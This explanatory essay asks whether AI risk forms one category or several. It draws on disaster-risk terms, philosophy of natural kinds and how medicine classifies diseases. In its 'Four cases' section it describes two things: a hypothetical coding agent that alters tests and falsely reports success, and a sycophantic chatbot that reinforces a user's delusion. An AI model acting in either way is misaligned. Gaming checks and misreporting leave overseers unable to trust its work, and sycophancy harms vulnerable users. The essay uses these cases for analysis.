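# Is AI risk one category or several?

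## What does it mean to ask whether AI risk is one category?

"AI risk" usually means the possible harms of artificial intelligence, which is software that does things that would normally take human intelligence, such as writing prose or judging a loan application. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that a chatbot and the software banks use to assess borrowers have almost nothing in common (*Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI*, a book extract in Spike, 2024). The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that a single field should cover every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems.

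It is unclear whether these two positions conflict, partly because of the word "risk" and partly because "belonging together" can mean several things.

### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm is the damage done, such as a missed treatment, a lost job or a death. A hazard is something that could cause harm, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet. In its terminology for disaster risk reduction, the United Nations also defines exposure as the situation of people, housing and other assets in places where a hazard could strike, and vulnerability as the conditions that make them more susceptible to its effects. If the hazard is a volcanic eruption, a town at the foot of the volcano is exposed, and it is also vulnerable if it has no evacuation plan.

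Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, start from the volcano and carry the scheme over to AI. Software that looks for skin cancer is risky mainly because of the hazard, since a wrong answer can kill. A recommender system, which picks what a social network shows each user next, may do little damage to any one person, but its exposure is enormous. A social robot in a care home meets few people and seldom injures any of them; there the worry is the vulnerability of the residents. Each component also invites its own remedy. Several countries banned asbestos, which removes the hazard. Closing a cracked bridge cuts exposure, and a spam filter makes the person behind it less vulnerable. (Computer-security specialists use "vulnerability" for a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit. The disaster planners' word describes whoever or whatever stands to suffer.)

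Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define it that way, and so does the European Union's AI Act. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

risk = probability of the harm × severity of the harm

A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills a hundred people and a one-in-ten chance of an accident that kills one person both come to 0.1 expected deaths. This calculation needs a probability, though, and sometimes nobody has one. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati make this point in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* about general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. Anyone could foresee that people would try to get a code-writing model to produce malicious software, but before the model was in wide use,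 it was unclear how to assign a probability to it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes five technical senses of the word, and lists of "AI risks" freely mix three of them. The entry illustrates these three with smoking. A risk can be an unwanted event, such as lung cancer, or the cause of one, such as smoking. It can also be the probability of an unwanted event, as in the roughly 50% risk that a smoking-related disease will shorten a smoker's life. Among AI risks, discrimination is an event, a badly chosen training target is a cause, and "a 10% risk of catastrophe" is a probability. Two people who agree on all the facts can therefore count different numbers of AI risks, because someone counting events will find many, while someone counting causes may find only a handful.

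### Predictive systems, generative models and agents

A predictive system takes in records about a person or an event, such as a patient's past bills or a machine's maintenance log, and produces a score or a forecast. Someone, such as a nurse, a loan officer or a manager, then decides what to do about it. In the extract from Narayanan and Kapoor that Spike presents, typical questions for such a system are how likely a piece of machinery is to fail in the next month and how well a job candidate will perform. The technology need not be new. In Princeton Engineering's interview *Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor*, Kapoor describes predictive AI as resting on decades-old tools.

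A generative model takes a prompt, such as a question, an instruction or a picture, and produces new text, images, computer code or speech. Its developers train it on a very large body of existing material, using a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections in an artificial neural network until the outputs improve. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules. The output's effects depend on who receives it. A student might hand it in, a patient might follow it as advice, or a fraudster might paste it into an email.

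An agent is given a goal, usually in everyday language, and takes a series of actions to achieve it. Bengio and colleagues describe the usual design, in which software that developers call scaffolding connects a general-purpose model to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer it can operate. The system plans a step, carries it out, takes in the result and plans the next one. The software takes these actions itself, and a person may check the work at intervals, at the end, or never.

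These groupings are loose and overlap. Many agents contain a generative model, and anyone can ask a generative model to score something out of ten. The groupings differ in what the output is used for and how many human decisions come between the output and its effects, so the same model can serve in all three roles.

### Four cases

Researchers have documented the hospital score below in detail. The other three cases are simplified types of incident.

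*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that picks out patients for extra help with complex health needs. The program predicted health-care costs rather than illness. Unequal access to care holds down spending on Black patients, so they were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

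A man who has begun to believe that strangers are sending him coded messages describes his evidence to a chatbot. The chatbot repeatedly accepts the premise and adds to it, and over some weeks his belief grows stronger. Its replies reflect what researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or validate its user even when that means giving false or harmful information.

**The coding agent.** A programmer asks an agent to fix a faulty program and supplies automated tests that the fixed version must pass. The agent alters the tests, or writes code that recognises them and returns the expected answers, and then reports success without fixing the fault. Bengio and colleagues report that a related problem has become more common in safety testing, where models exploit loopholes in evaluations.

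An employer gives an AI agent a job description and several hundred applications. The agent, which runs on a language model (a generative model for text), reads the applications, ranks the candidates, writes the rejections and sends them. It is a predictive system, a generative model and an agent at once, so it is hard to treat the three as separate categories.

### Three separate questions

The question of whether these four cases are "the same kind of thing" could be about whether the same processes produce the harms, so that a person who understood one case would already know something about the next. The hospital score and the coding agent look different, but in both the software did well on a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people actually wanted. Cost stood in for illness in the hospital score, and passing the tests stood in for working code in the coding agent's task.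 We would need evidence to know how deep this similarity goes, and the delusion case may or may not share it.

A separate question is whether a single research field, with shared journals, training, conferences and funding, should study all AI risks. Shared causes would be one reason to say yes, but problems with different causes may also be solved with the same methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries also influence which researchers politicians and the public treat as experts.

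The question can also be a legal one, about whether one body of rules, or one regulator, should govern all AI risks. The answer depends on who can prevent the harm, what an inspector can check, and who should pay when things go wrong. A legislature might sensibly write one rule for two unrelated dangers because the same companies create both. It might also divide the rules for a single danger between hospitals and banks, since they already answer to different authorities.

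Whether hazards count as one category can depend on whether we ask about their causes, the science that studies them, or how they are managed. Earthquakes, floods and chemical spills have no common cause. Earthquakes start in the rock, floods usually start with the weather, and chemical spills start with industrial failures. Seismologists, hydrologists and chemical engineers train separately and mostly read different journals. Yet the United Nations places all three hazards under one framework of risk management. It also recommends warning systems that handle several hazards together, because it holds that coordination makes warnings more efficient and consistent. A country can therefore use one emergency service for all three.

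The United Nations calls tsunamis difficult to categorise because undersea earthquakes and other geological events set them off, but they reach land as a coastal water hazard. A classification by cause would group them with earthquakes, but a town planner deciding how close to the shore people may build has better reason to group them with storm surges. Neither grouping is wrong, and which one to use depends on its purpose.

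The disaster scheme of hazard, exposure and vulnerability describes a volcano about as well as it describes a robot in a care home. AI threats would fit it whether or not they shared a cause, so the fact that they all fit is no evidence that they share one.

The dispute between the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor and the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini now looks less direct. The computer scientists mainly discuss how the technologies work, who uses them and how they fail. The philosophers discuss which concept of a research field it would be best to have. Their views would conflict only if a field needed a common mechanism to unify it, and that premise needs a separate argument.

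### Lumping and splitting

Lumping means treating several things as one category, and splitting means dividing one category into several. The terms come from naturalists' disputes over how many species to recognise, and physicians later applied them to diseases. Either can be a mistake, and the two mistakes have different consequences.

When people wrongly group different things together, they apply evidence about one to another. The extract in Spike describes an imaginary world where the only word for any form of transport is "vehicle". People there argue furiously over whether vehicles are good for the environment, without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. After a breakthrough in rocketry, customers call their car dealers to ask when the faster models will arrive. A manager makes the same mistake about AI when they see how much better chatbots have become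 and conclude that software for scoring job candidates must have improved too.

Remedies transfer poorly for the same reason, as the later history of the hospital score illustrates. The original study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes, but its result held up elsewhere. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer found the same bias when it checked national data on over 3.5 million people. With the researchers' help, it then tried a version that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which cut the bias by 86% on one measure. The finding presumably carried over because the national data concerned the same product, predicting the same quantity. The repair would not help the man with the coded messages, because his chatbot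 has no cost variable to replace. Nor would he benefit if a regulator made every AI company audit its scores for racial disparities, though patients would.

Wrong splitting wastes effort in a duller way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that chemical, nuclear and electrical engineers discuss the same basic safety ideas under different names, so that work in one branch can easily pass the others by. But splitting can also make a danger look much smaller than it is, and the same entry has an example that shows how. Suppose a factory hall has three safety valves, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

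1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

or one in a billion. They are probably not independent, because a single fire in the hall could destroy all three, and so could one mistake repeated by the maintenance crew. If such a fire has even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of happening, the true figure is at least a hundred thousand times higher than the calculation suggests.

Something similar could happen with AI products. One company's customer-service chatbot may run on another company's model, and the same model may also be used in a coding agent and a screening agent. A flaw in the model could then appear in all three products. If three regulators each examined one product, they would record the flaw as three small, unrelated risks.

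Wrong lumping resembles what statisticians call a type I error, or false alarm, because it asserts a connection that does not exist, and wrong splitting resembles a type II error, or miss. Scientists generally guard harder against false alarms, but practical decisions can reverse that priority. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an aircraft engine may have a serious defect, and it is better to delay the flight and find the engine sound than to take off and find it defective. By the same reasoning, a scientist may decline to call two AI failures a single phenomenon when the evidence is thin, and a safety regulator with the same evidence may investigate them as linked until someone shows that they are not.

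## What makes a category more than a convenient label?

We need a standard for good categories before we can call it a mistake to lump things together or split them apart. Philosophers look for one in their work on natural kinds, which are non-arbitrary categories that reflect how the world is organised and so support explanation and prediction. *Natural Kinds* (Khalidi, 2023) contrasts the element beryllium with the collection of all elements whose names begin with the letter b. Samples are easy to sort into either category. But a chemist who finds that one sample of beryllium melts at 1,560 kelvin can expect the next sample to do the same, while she can't infer anything about barium from the melting point of bromine.

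Projectability is the degree to which what we learn about some members of a category holds for the others. A category can lack it even when its defining property is scientifically respectable. A laptop and a pineapple may both have a mass of exactly one kilogram, but knowing this lets us infer almost nothing else they have in common.

Jade is a more instructive failure because it looks like a kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* points out that the name covers two distinct minerals, though many people suppose it is one. Jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium, and nephrite is a silicate of calcium and magnesium. Both are tough, often green, and take a good polish, so the word works well enough for carvers and jewellers. But a mineralogist who measured the density of a jadeite bead and recorded it as the density of jade would be wrong about nephrite.

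### Essences and clusters

On the oldest account, jade is no more than a convenient label because it has no essence. An essence is a property, or set of properties, that all members of a kind have and nothing else has. For example, all beryllium atoms, and no others, have four protons. Khalidi lists three further demands that essentialists often make of these properties: the kind could not have lacked them, they lie within the thing itself rather than in its relations to other things, and they belong to its microscopic structure. Chemical elements plausibly meet all these demands, as do electrons, with their fixed mass, charge and spin.

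No set of genes or traits belongs to all and only the members of the fruit fly species *Drosophila melanogaster*. If anything makes an animal a member, it is probably its ancestry, which is a relation to other animals. An essentialist, who thinks the members of a natural kind must share intrinsic properties that nothing else has, can reply that species are therefore not natural kinds. But the same reasoning would exclude most of the categories in biology, geology and psychology on the basis of a philosophical theory, however well those categories work.

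In the late 1980s the philosopher Richard Boyd offered a looser account, now the most widely held in the philosophy of biology, in which kinds are "homeostatic property clusters". A kind must have a cluster of "often co-occurring properties" and mechanisms that "bring about their co-occurrence" (Boyd, quoted in Slater 2014, *Natural Kindness*). No single property is required, so a dog that loses a leg is still a dog. Dogs tend to have four legs, two eyes and one mouth. On Boyd's account, according to *Scientific kinds* (Ereshefsky and Reydon 2014), this is because they share ancestors, develop in similar ways and live in similar conditions. Philosophers have applied the same idea to diseases, whose symptoms tend to occur together although few patients have them all.

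Jade arguably meets Boyd's first condition, since its toughness, colour and polish occur together. It fails the second because no single process produces them in both minerals.

### Doing without the mechanism

Several critics think the second condition is too strict. As far as physicists know, an electron has no internal mechanism that holds its mass, charge and spin together. Khalidi adds the example of male and female, which biologists generalise about across species even though the mechanism of sexual differentiation varies. In humans the X and Y chromosomes mainly control it, in many reptiles the temperature of the environment does, and other lineages have other mechanisms.

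Khalidi's own proposal, the simple causal theory, requires causation but not a mechanism. A kind is a property or group of properties that regularly brings about many others, and a mechanism is only one way this can happen. Khalidi pictures kinds as nodes in a network of causes, with many arrows leading out of them. The theory does not fully cover the electron, because its three basic properties explain the rest of its behaviour but nothing known explains why those three go together. Some philosophers object that the theory admits far too many kinds, since any property that reliably causes one other property would qualify. Khalidi is not very worried by this, because such two-property kinds seem to be uncommon, and having a great many kinds may just mean that the world is complicated.

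Slater drops the causal requirement as well. On this account, prediction requires only a stable cluster, meaning that finding some of the properties reliably indicates the rest. Slater compares the cluster to a clique of friends. If you see three of them at the mall, the other two are probably there, and you can infer this without knowing what keeps them together. The account is attractive when nobody knows the causes.

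Slater's account also has a weakness, which *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (Onishi and Serpico, 2021) illustrates with an insect. Biologists found tiny gears on the hind legs of a young planthopper that keep the legs in time when it jumps. We can reasonably expect other young planthoppers to have the same gears, because such an intricate structure must have a genetic, developmental or evolutionary reason, which the others presumably share. A record of which known features have occurred together gives no such grounds for expecting a newly discovered feature in other cases. Slater's account therefore seems good enough for making predictions from familiar features, but weaker for extending a new discovery from one case to the rest.

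Ereshefsky and Reydon object more broadly that Boyd's account fits scientific practice badly, because it includes kinds that scientists reject and leaves out kinds that they use every day. Their main example is how microbiologists sort microbes into species. Microbiologists build a family tree from a genetic marker, then usually require 70% similarity on a test of how well DNA from two organisms binds together, and then compare as many observable traits as they can. The 70% threshold is roughly where genetic and observable similarity tend to coincide, and it doesn't come from a theory. Microbiologists want categories that are stable and easy to identify, and they don't include the underlying causes in the definition. Genes raise a different difficulty, because molecular biologists identify them partly by what they do, and one stretch of DNA can contribute to several products, while several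 disconnected stretches usually contribute to one.

Khalidi responds to the microbe example by drawing on another philosopher, Lemeire, who notes that even the scientists who use the microbe classification scheme describe it as pragmatic and arbitrary. If they are right, the scheme is a convenient label, though a very useful one, and a theory of natural kinds doesn't have to account for it. That reply would not work for genes, but genes are a problem mainly for Boyd, since Khalidi's theory allows a kind to be based on what its members do, whatever they are made of.

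### Three reasons why features occur together

When two features keep turning up in the same cases, they may have a common cause, they may cause each other, or the link may come from how someone selected the cases.

Take the common cause first, with some invented numbers. The cause is present half the time. When it is present, each feature appears with probability 0.8, and when it is absent, with probability 0.1. Neither feature has any influence on the other. Then:

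P(A) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

P(A and B) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.325

P(B, given A) = 0.325 / 0.45 ≈ 0.72

By symmetry, B also has probability 0.45 overall, and finding A raises it to 0.72. This happens only because A is evidence for the cause, whose probability rises to 0.89 once we find A. If we already know whether the cause is present, finding A doesn't change the probability of B, which is 0.8 with the cause and 0.1 without it.

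Suppressing A in every case would leave B at 0.45, but removing the cause would bring both features down to 0.1.

Features can also occur together because they cause one another, without needing a common cause. A restaurant's reputation brings queues, and the queues add to its reputation, so an owner who got rid of the queues might weaken the reputation too. Some psychiatrists think that certain symptoms sustain each other in this way. Boyd's definition allowed from the start that some properties in a cluster might simply favour the presence of the others.

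The way incidents are selected for a database can make unrelated features seem to cluster. Suppose features A and B are unrelated across 400 incidents, with 100 having both, 100 only A, 100 only B and 100 neither. Incidents with both are more striking, so a database records all of those but only one in ten of the others. It then holds 100 incidents with both features and 10 of each other type. Among the recorded incidents, 91% of those with A also have B, compared with 50% of those without A. An analyst who saw only the database would think that the two features belonged together. If the database instead recorded every incident with at least one feature and no others, all the incidents without A would have B, compared with half of those with A, so the features would seem to occur together less often than expected by chance.

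A definition can also act as a filter. If a category includes only cases that have both features, its members must share them, so we learn nothing new by finding that they do.

### Craver's argument about mechanisms

If clusters can mislead, it seems sensible to sort things by their underlying mechanisms instead, with one kind for each mechanism. Under this rule, a cluster that turns out to have two mechanisms counts as two kinds, and two supposed kinds that turn out to share a mechanism count as one.

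Neuroscientists reasoned in much this way about memory. *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* retells the case of H. M., a patient with life-threatening epilepsy. To relieve it, surgeons removed the hippocampus from both sides of his brain. He could still read, write and learn new manual skills, but could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events. Neuroscientists now treat memory for facts and events (declarative memory) and memory for skills (procedural memory) as separate kinds.

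Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) that the rule cannot settle such questions on its own, because people have to decide what counts as one mechanism. An example from Khalidi shows the difficulty. Arctic cod and the notothenioid fish of the Antarctic both survive in freezing water because their bodies make antifreeze proteins, but the two groups make these proteins with different genes. Someone has to decide whether this is one mechanism or two.

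The proteins share a mechanism at the level of what they do, so under the rule we would lump them together, but at the level of the genes there are two mechanisms, so we would split them. We could also describe the mechanism more abstractly, as whatever keeps an animal from freezing, and then a seal's blubber would belong with the proteins. Or we could add detail until every individual fish had its own mechanism. Craver argues that no level is naturally the correct one, and that we choose a level according to what we want to explain or do.

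Onishi and Serpico report that Craver anticipated an obvious response, which is to count only the differences that affect how the mechanism behaves. We detect differences through their effects, so any difference we can detect must have some effect, and dismissing an effect as too small means judging it too small for our purposes.

Craver finds that interests also affect which mechanism we look at and where we say it ends. An evolutionary biologist may care how each group of fish acquired its antifreeze, while a biochemist may care how the proteins work today, and they could reasonably draw up different lists of kinds. The proteins clearly belong to the mechanism, and perhaps the blood that carries them does too, but whether to include the organs that keep the fish alive depends on which phenomenon we are trying to explain. According to the summary in *In Response to Craver* (2016), Craver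 accepts that, as a result, two scientists with different problems may classify the same things differently without either being more correct.

Defenders of Boyd can reply that the rule was too simple. Boyd wrote of mechanisms in the plural, and the example of dogs already involves ancestry, development and environment. A kind may rest on several mechanisms acting together, so finding a second one does not automatically justify splitting it. Craver (2004) had made a related point in *Dissociable realization and kind splitting*, which compares two similar arguments for splitting, only one of which succeeds. The reply protects Boyd's account against hasty splitting, but it does less to answer the main objection, because someone still has to say which mechanisms belong to the set and when two sets are similar enough to count as the same.

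Another option is to ignore mechanisms and sort things by how they respond when we interfere with them. The philosopher Benjamin Jantzen developed a version of this. One of his examples is how chemists identify an unknown solution. They add a reagent, see whether a solid forms, and choose the next reagent accordingly. For Jantzen, members of a kind are unaffected by the same changes. Onishi and Serpico doubt that this keeps human interests out of the sorting. People differ in their allergies and in how they react to insults. If every such difference counted, each person could be a separate kind, so someone has to decide which differences to ignore.

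I do not conclude from this that categories are simply up to us, and neither do Onishi and Serpico. People choose their purposes, but they do not choose whether a category serves a given purpose. Jadeite and nephrite differ in density whatever we decide. When two purposes call for two groupings, as with tsunamis, both groupings can be real in Khalidi's view. For example, a honeybee larva belongs with adult honeybees in a study of ancestry and with lobster larvae in a study of development.

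Brigandt, in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About ‘Natural Kinds’*, goes further and proposes that we should always examine a kind together with the human aims it serves. The right boundary is the one that best serves those aims. They include prediction and explanation, but also practical, ethical and political aims, and Brigandt thinks that the values of the people a classification affects, such as those who receive a psychiatric diagnosis, may have to count. One aim can favour a wider category and another a narrower one. This does not permit drawing lines wherever it is politically convenient, because someone who defends a category by its aims has to state those aims first and then show that the category serves them. People who argue over categories often neglect to state their aims.

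### Calls to abolish "emotion" and "concept"

Some scientists and philosophers have concluded that a familiar category is too mixed to keep. Taylor (2018), in *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds*, examines two such arguments about psychology. Paul Griffiths argued that the states we call emotions are too different for a single science to cover, and that psychologists should eliminate the term. Edouard Machery said the same of "concept". Psychologists have described concepts as prototypes (summaries of what is typical, such as an average dog), as exemplars (memories of particular dogs) and as theories (knowledge of why dogs are as they are). Machery holds that all three exist and that each is a natural kind, but that they don't form a single natural kind together.

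Daniel Weiskopf disagrees with Machery. He argues that all concepts can combine with others, as WOODEN and SPOON combine to give WOODEN SPOON, and that people store all of them in long-term memory. He also argues that people acquire prototypes and exemplars through the same process, which compares the structure of different items. Machery grants most of this but replies that it is true only at a general level. He argues that prototypes, exemplars and theories probably play different parts when concepts combine, and that different rules probably govern how memory stores and retrieves them.

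Taylor argues that Weiskopf and Machery hardly disagree about the facts. Both rely on Boyd's account, which requires members of a kind to share many properties but does not specify how many, or how finely to describe the properties and the mechanisms behind them. Weiskopf accepts a few shared features described broadly, while Machery wants many, described in detail. Taylor concludes that it is indeterminate whether concepts or emotions are natural kinds, and recommends looking at how psychologists use the categories to predict and explain.

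That seems right as far as it goes. Mixed membership is a good reason to check whether a finding about exemplars also holds for prototypes. It gives weaker support to the proposal to drop the word "concept", which psychologists may still want when they ask how the three work together.

### Can things people make form kinds?

A thermostat, unlike beryllium, exists because somebody designed it, and the designer could have chosen differently. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, thinks "natural" is a poor word for types of machinery and would speak only of "relevant" kinds. This objection is partly to the word. Brigandt tells students that "natural" refers to fitting reality, and that the members of a kind need not be natural objects. Vitamin C from a factory is the same substance as vitamin C from an orange, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers rutherfordium, an element that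 exists only because physicists make it, a good candidate for a natural kind.

Made things might support prediction for at least two reasons. The first is that they can share a function. Thermostats all switch a heater on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, although some contain a strip of two metals that bends with the temperature and others an electrical sensor called a thermocouple. The second is that they can be copied. Khalidi describes the philosopher Ruth Millikan's idea of historical kinds, whose members resemble one another because people or organisms reproduced them from earlier members or from the same model. The idea covers species as well as cars and screwdrivers. Copying is a common cause in the sense of the worked example, so a manufacturer's mistake in a template will turn up in every copy.

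The two reasons support different predictions. We can infer from a thermostat's function what it will do on a cold night, but a fault in one model's metal strip is little evidence about a model with a thermocouple. We can infer hidden faults from shared copying, but only while the makers keep copying. A redesign can end such a kind within a year, whereas beryllium's melting point won't change. So things people make can form kinds, but the people who study them have to keep checking that their findings still hold.

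### Four tests

None of these theories has won general agreement. Brigandt reports David Ludwig's view that once we know whether a category has a mechanism, a causal network or a stable cluster behind it, we learn nothing more by asking whether it is a natural kind. For a disputed category such as "AI risk", the theories are more useful as a source of tests, which a category can pass to a greater or lesser degree.

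Researchers can test whether a category is projectable by predicting that a finding about some members will hold for others that nobody has examined, and then checking. The finding must not be part of the category's definition. Every AI risk involves a possible harm, so finding a possible harm in the next one confirms nothing. It also helps to test the same prediction on a wider category. If a finding about AI systems holds equally well for lifts and spreadsheets, it is about machines or people in general rather than AI in particular.

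To test for a shared mechanism, researchers trace how the features arise in each member and check whether the same process, or set of processes, produces them. The calculation with A and B also suggests a statistical check. If two features are still correlated when researchers hold the suspected cause fixed, something else links them, possibly the way the cases were collected.

A shared response to intervention can be easier to establish, because researchers do not need to understand the mechanism. They change one thing and observe whether the members of the category change in the same way. Crude interventions are weak evidence, though. Cutting off the electricity stops both a lift and a refrigerator, but that is not a good reason to study them together. The intervention has to act on the supposed common cause and leave most other things alone.

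Choosing the right level of detail is partly a matter of judgement, for the reasons Craver gives, and the other three results all depend on that choice. Weiskopf and Machery could run every test on concepts and still disagree, because they never specified how much similarity they required. The remedy is to state the purpose first, start with a broad category, and divide it only where narrower categories predict or guide action noticeably better. For example, someone deciding where in a room to put a thermostat can treat all thermostats as one kind, but someone repairing a broken one needs to know whether it contains a metal strip.

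## How does medicine decide when two diseases are one?

The geneticist Victor McKusick brought the naturalists' words "lumpers" and "splitters" into medicine with a 1969 paper, *On Lumpers and Splitters, or the Nosology of Genetic Disease*. Nosology, the classification of diseases, is hard for inherited diseases because one faulty gene can cause trouble in seemingly unrelated organs, and faults in different genes can produce patients who look alike. People with Marfan syndrome, for example, may have long limbs, dislocated eye lenses and a dangerously wide aorta, all because one faulty gene weakens connective tissue. Physicians were right to lump these problems together, but they also diagnosed Marfan syndrome in some long-limbed people with dislocated lenses who had a different disease. In the 1960s, doctors discovered that these people had homocystinuria, which comes from a faulty enzyme.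 High doses of vitamin B6 help many people with homocystinuria but do nothing for Marfan syndrome, so separating the two diseases helped those patients.

Doctors have never settled on one rule for deciding when two diseases are one. According to *The case for a meta‐nosological investigation of pragmatic disease definition and classification*, modern medicine defines some diseases by their symptoms and others by their causes, their biological mechanisms, the available treatments, historical precedent or the exclusion of other diagnoses.

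### Diseases as mechanisms

Some philosophers think mechanisms are a better basis for classifying diseases than the other criteria. In 2022 Harriet Fagerberg argued that each disease is a natural kind, because one feature of it explains why its other features tend to occur together. In *Intrinsic Kinds in Internal Medicine* (2024), Raburn says this feature has to explain the disease's symptoms, scan and blood test results, course, and response to treatment. In asthma, the airways become inflamed and tighten, which explains the wheezing, the cough, and the relief that an inhaler brings.

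*Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (de Canson, 2026) presents the latest version of the view. It adds that the explanatory feature is always a mechanism, a system of parts that act on one another. Diseases would then fit Boyd's account of kinds. The argument is conditional, and de Canson aims only to persuade people who already think that diseases are natural kinds.

De Canson's main example is multiple sclerosis. Immune cells called T cells attack myelin, the sheath that insulates nerve fibres, and attract other immune cells that destroy more of it. The damage leaves plaques and disrupts signals along the nerves. A plaque on the optic nerve impairs sight, and plaques in the brain or spinal cord appear as lesions on a scan. Drugs that suppress the immune system help many patients because immune cells do the damage, and disability tends to increase as more myelin disappears. The explanation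 has gaps, since nobody understands how this process causes fatigue, which many patients find the most debilitating symptom, or why patients respond differently to the same drug. De Canson replies that the view concerns what the disease is, including parts nobody has discovered yet.

"Cause" is ambiguous here. Smoking is a historical cause of lung cancer, since it comes before the disease and helps to bring it on. The underlying cause is the uncontrolled division of cells in the lung, which goes on for as long as the disease lasts. Sorting illnesses by historical cause would put lung cancer with coronary heart disease, in which too little blood flows through the heart's arteries, because smoking can lead to either. It would also separate a smoker's lung tumour from a very similar one in somebody who never smoked. A campaign against smoking prevents both diseases, but a surgeon can't treat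 blocked arteries by removing a tumour. (A company's rush to release an AI product would likewise be a historical cause, and failures with quite different mechanisms could follow from it.)

### Fever of unknown origin

Some diagnoses seem to be counterexamples. Doctors call a fever one "of unknown origin" when it persists and tests have not found the cause. One patient with this diagnosis may have a hidden infection and another a cancer, so a doctor who learns what is wrong with one learns very little about the other.

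De Canson accepts that this category is not a natural kind and concludes that it is not a disease either. The patients are still ill, and each presumably has some disease that the label doesn't identify. Slightly low iron often has no effects, and de Canson doesn't count it as a disease. Iron deficiency anaemia does count, because the shortage of iron reduces haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and the lack of oxygen makes people tired and breathless. A broken bone is an injury rather than a disease, because the break itself explains the pain with no further mechanism.

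These verdicts match how doctors talk. They also make the theory hard to refute, because a condition without a suitable mechanism no longer counts as a disease and so can't be a counterexample to the claim that all diseases have one. The better evidence for the view is that when doctors notice symptoms that tend to occur together, researchers look for a mechanism and have often found one.

### Which classification for which purpose?

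Craver's question about the right level of detail arises in multiple sclerosis too. In the relapsing-remitting form, some immune cells help repair the myelin, and symptoms ease between attacks. In the primary-progressive form, this repair never happens and symptoms don't ease. De Canson accepts that whether these are two diseases or two forms of one depends on our purposes, and doctors already switch between the broad and narrow diagnoses as needed. But nobody can make multiple sclerosis and heart disease a single disease by deciding to, because no mechanism underlies just those two.

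Erasmus (2026), in *A goal-directed approach to disease classification*, argues that the medical goal should decide whether doctors classify diseases by what brings them on, by their symptoms or by their mechanisms. Erasmus (2021), in *Predicting the Effectiveness of Medical Interventions*, had already applied an earlier version of the argument to ischaemic heart disease, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood. Someone planning a prevention programme needs to know about smoking, inactivity and obesity. A doctor seeing a patient with chest pain and swollen legs starts from the symptoms, and a researcher developing a drug needs to know how the arteries narrow.

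Choosing a treatment from symptoms alone can be dangerous. A blocked artery in the brain and a bleeding one can both leave a stroke patient with a partly paralysed face and trouble speaking. A drug that dissolves clots treats a blockage but can make bleeding worse, so doctors scan the brain before choosing a treatment.

Classifying by historical cause works well for infections. Doctors define tuberculosis by its bacteria because antibiotics can attack them. They do this even though about 90% of people who carry the bacterium have no symptoms, so other factors must help to bring on the illness. The method is harder to apply to chronic disease. Smart (2014), in *On the classification of diseases*, would define a disease by all the combinations of events that are each enough to cause it. Erasmus points out that no single risk factor is necessary for ischaemic heart disease and that risk factors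 vary between patients, so the list of combinations may be too long to finish. Smart answers that an unfinished list can still improve our understanding and show causes we can change.

Like de Canson, Erasmus prefers to classify diseases by mechanism when predicting whether a treatment will work. They differ more over conditions such as nodding disease, which affects children in parts of South Sudan and causes seizures when they eat or feel cold. Its cause was unknown when Erasmus wrote, and doctors often gave the children anticonvulsants. Erasmus considers a classification by symptoms legitimate if it helps with a task like treating these children. De Canson would treat it as a provisional name for whatever mechanism researchers eventually find. Erasmus's position seems more useful to a doctor treating a sick child, though de Canson's gives researchers a reason to keep looking for the mechanism.

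A new classification can also redirect research. Some scientists want to rename Alzheimer's disease "type 3 diabetes" because they think its cognitive symptoms arise when the brain uses glucose poorly. Erasmus expects that if their colleagues agreed, funding would shift from clearing the protein plaques in patients' brains towards studying metabolism.

### Diabetes

Doctors diagnose diabetes by one sign, high blood sugar, which several mechanisms can produce. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells in the pancreas that make insulin, the hormone that lets the body take up sugar from the blood. In type 2, the body responds poorly to insulin and the pancreas can't make enough to compensate. An international group set out this division in 1979, according to *Type 2 diabetes subgroups and potential medication strategies*, and the two types are still the main classes.

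Type 1 and type 2 diabetes raise blood sugar through different mechanisms, but the damage that follows is partly the same. High blood sugar damages small blood vessels whatever raised it, so people with either type can lose their sight or their kidney function. Large trials in both types have found that lowering blood sugar reduces this damage. An eye clinic can therefore screen all its diabetic patients in much the same way. But someone with type 1 diabetes will die without insulin, while many people with type 2 manage with tablets or a change of diet. Narrower distinctions can also affect treatment. Some babies have diabetes because a mutation keeps a channel open in their insulin-producing cells, and most can take tablets that close the channel, rather than insulin injections.

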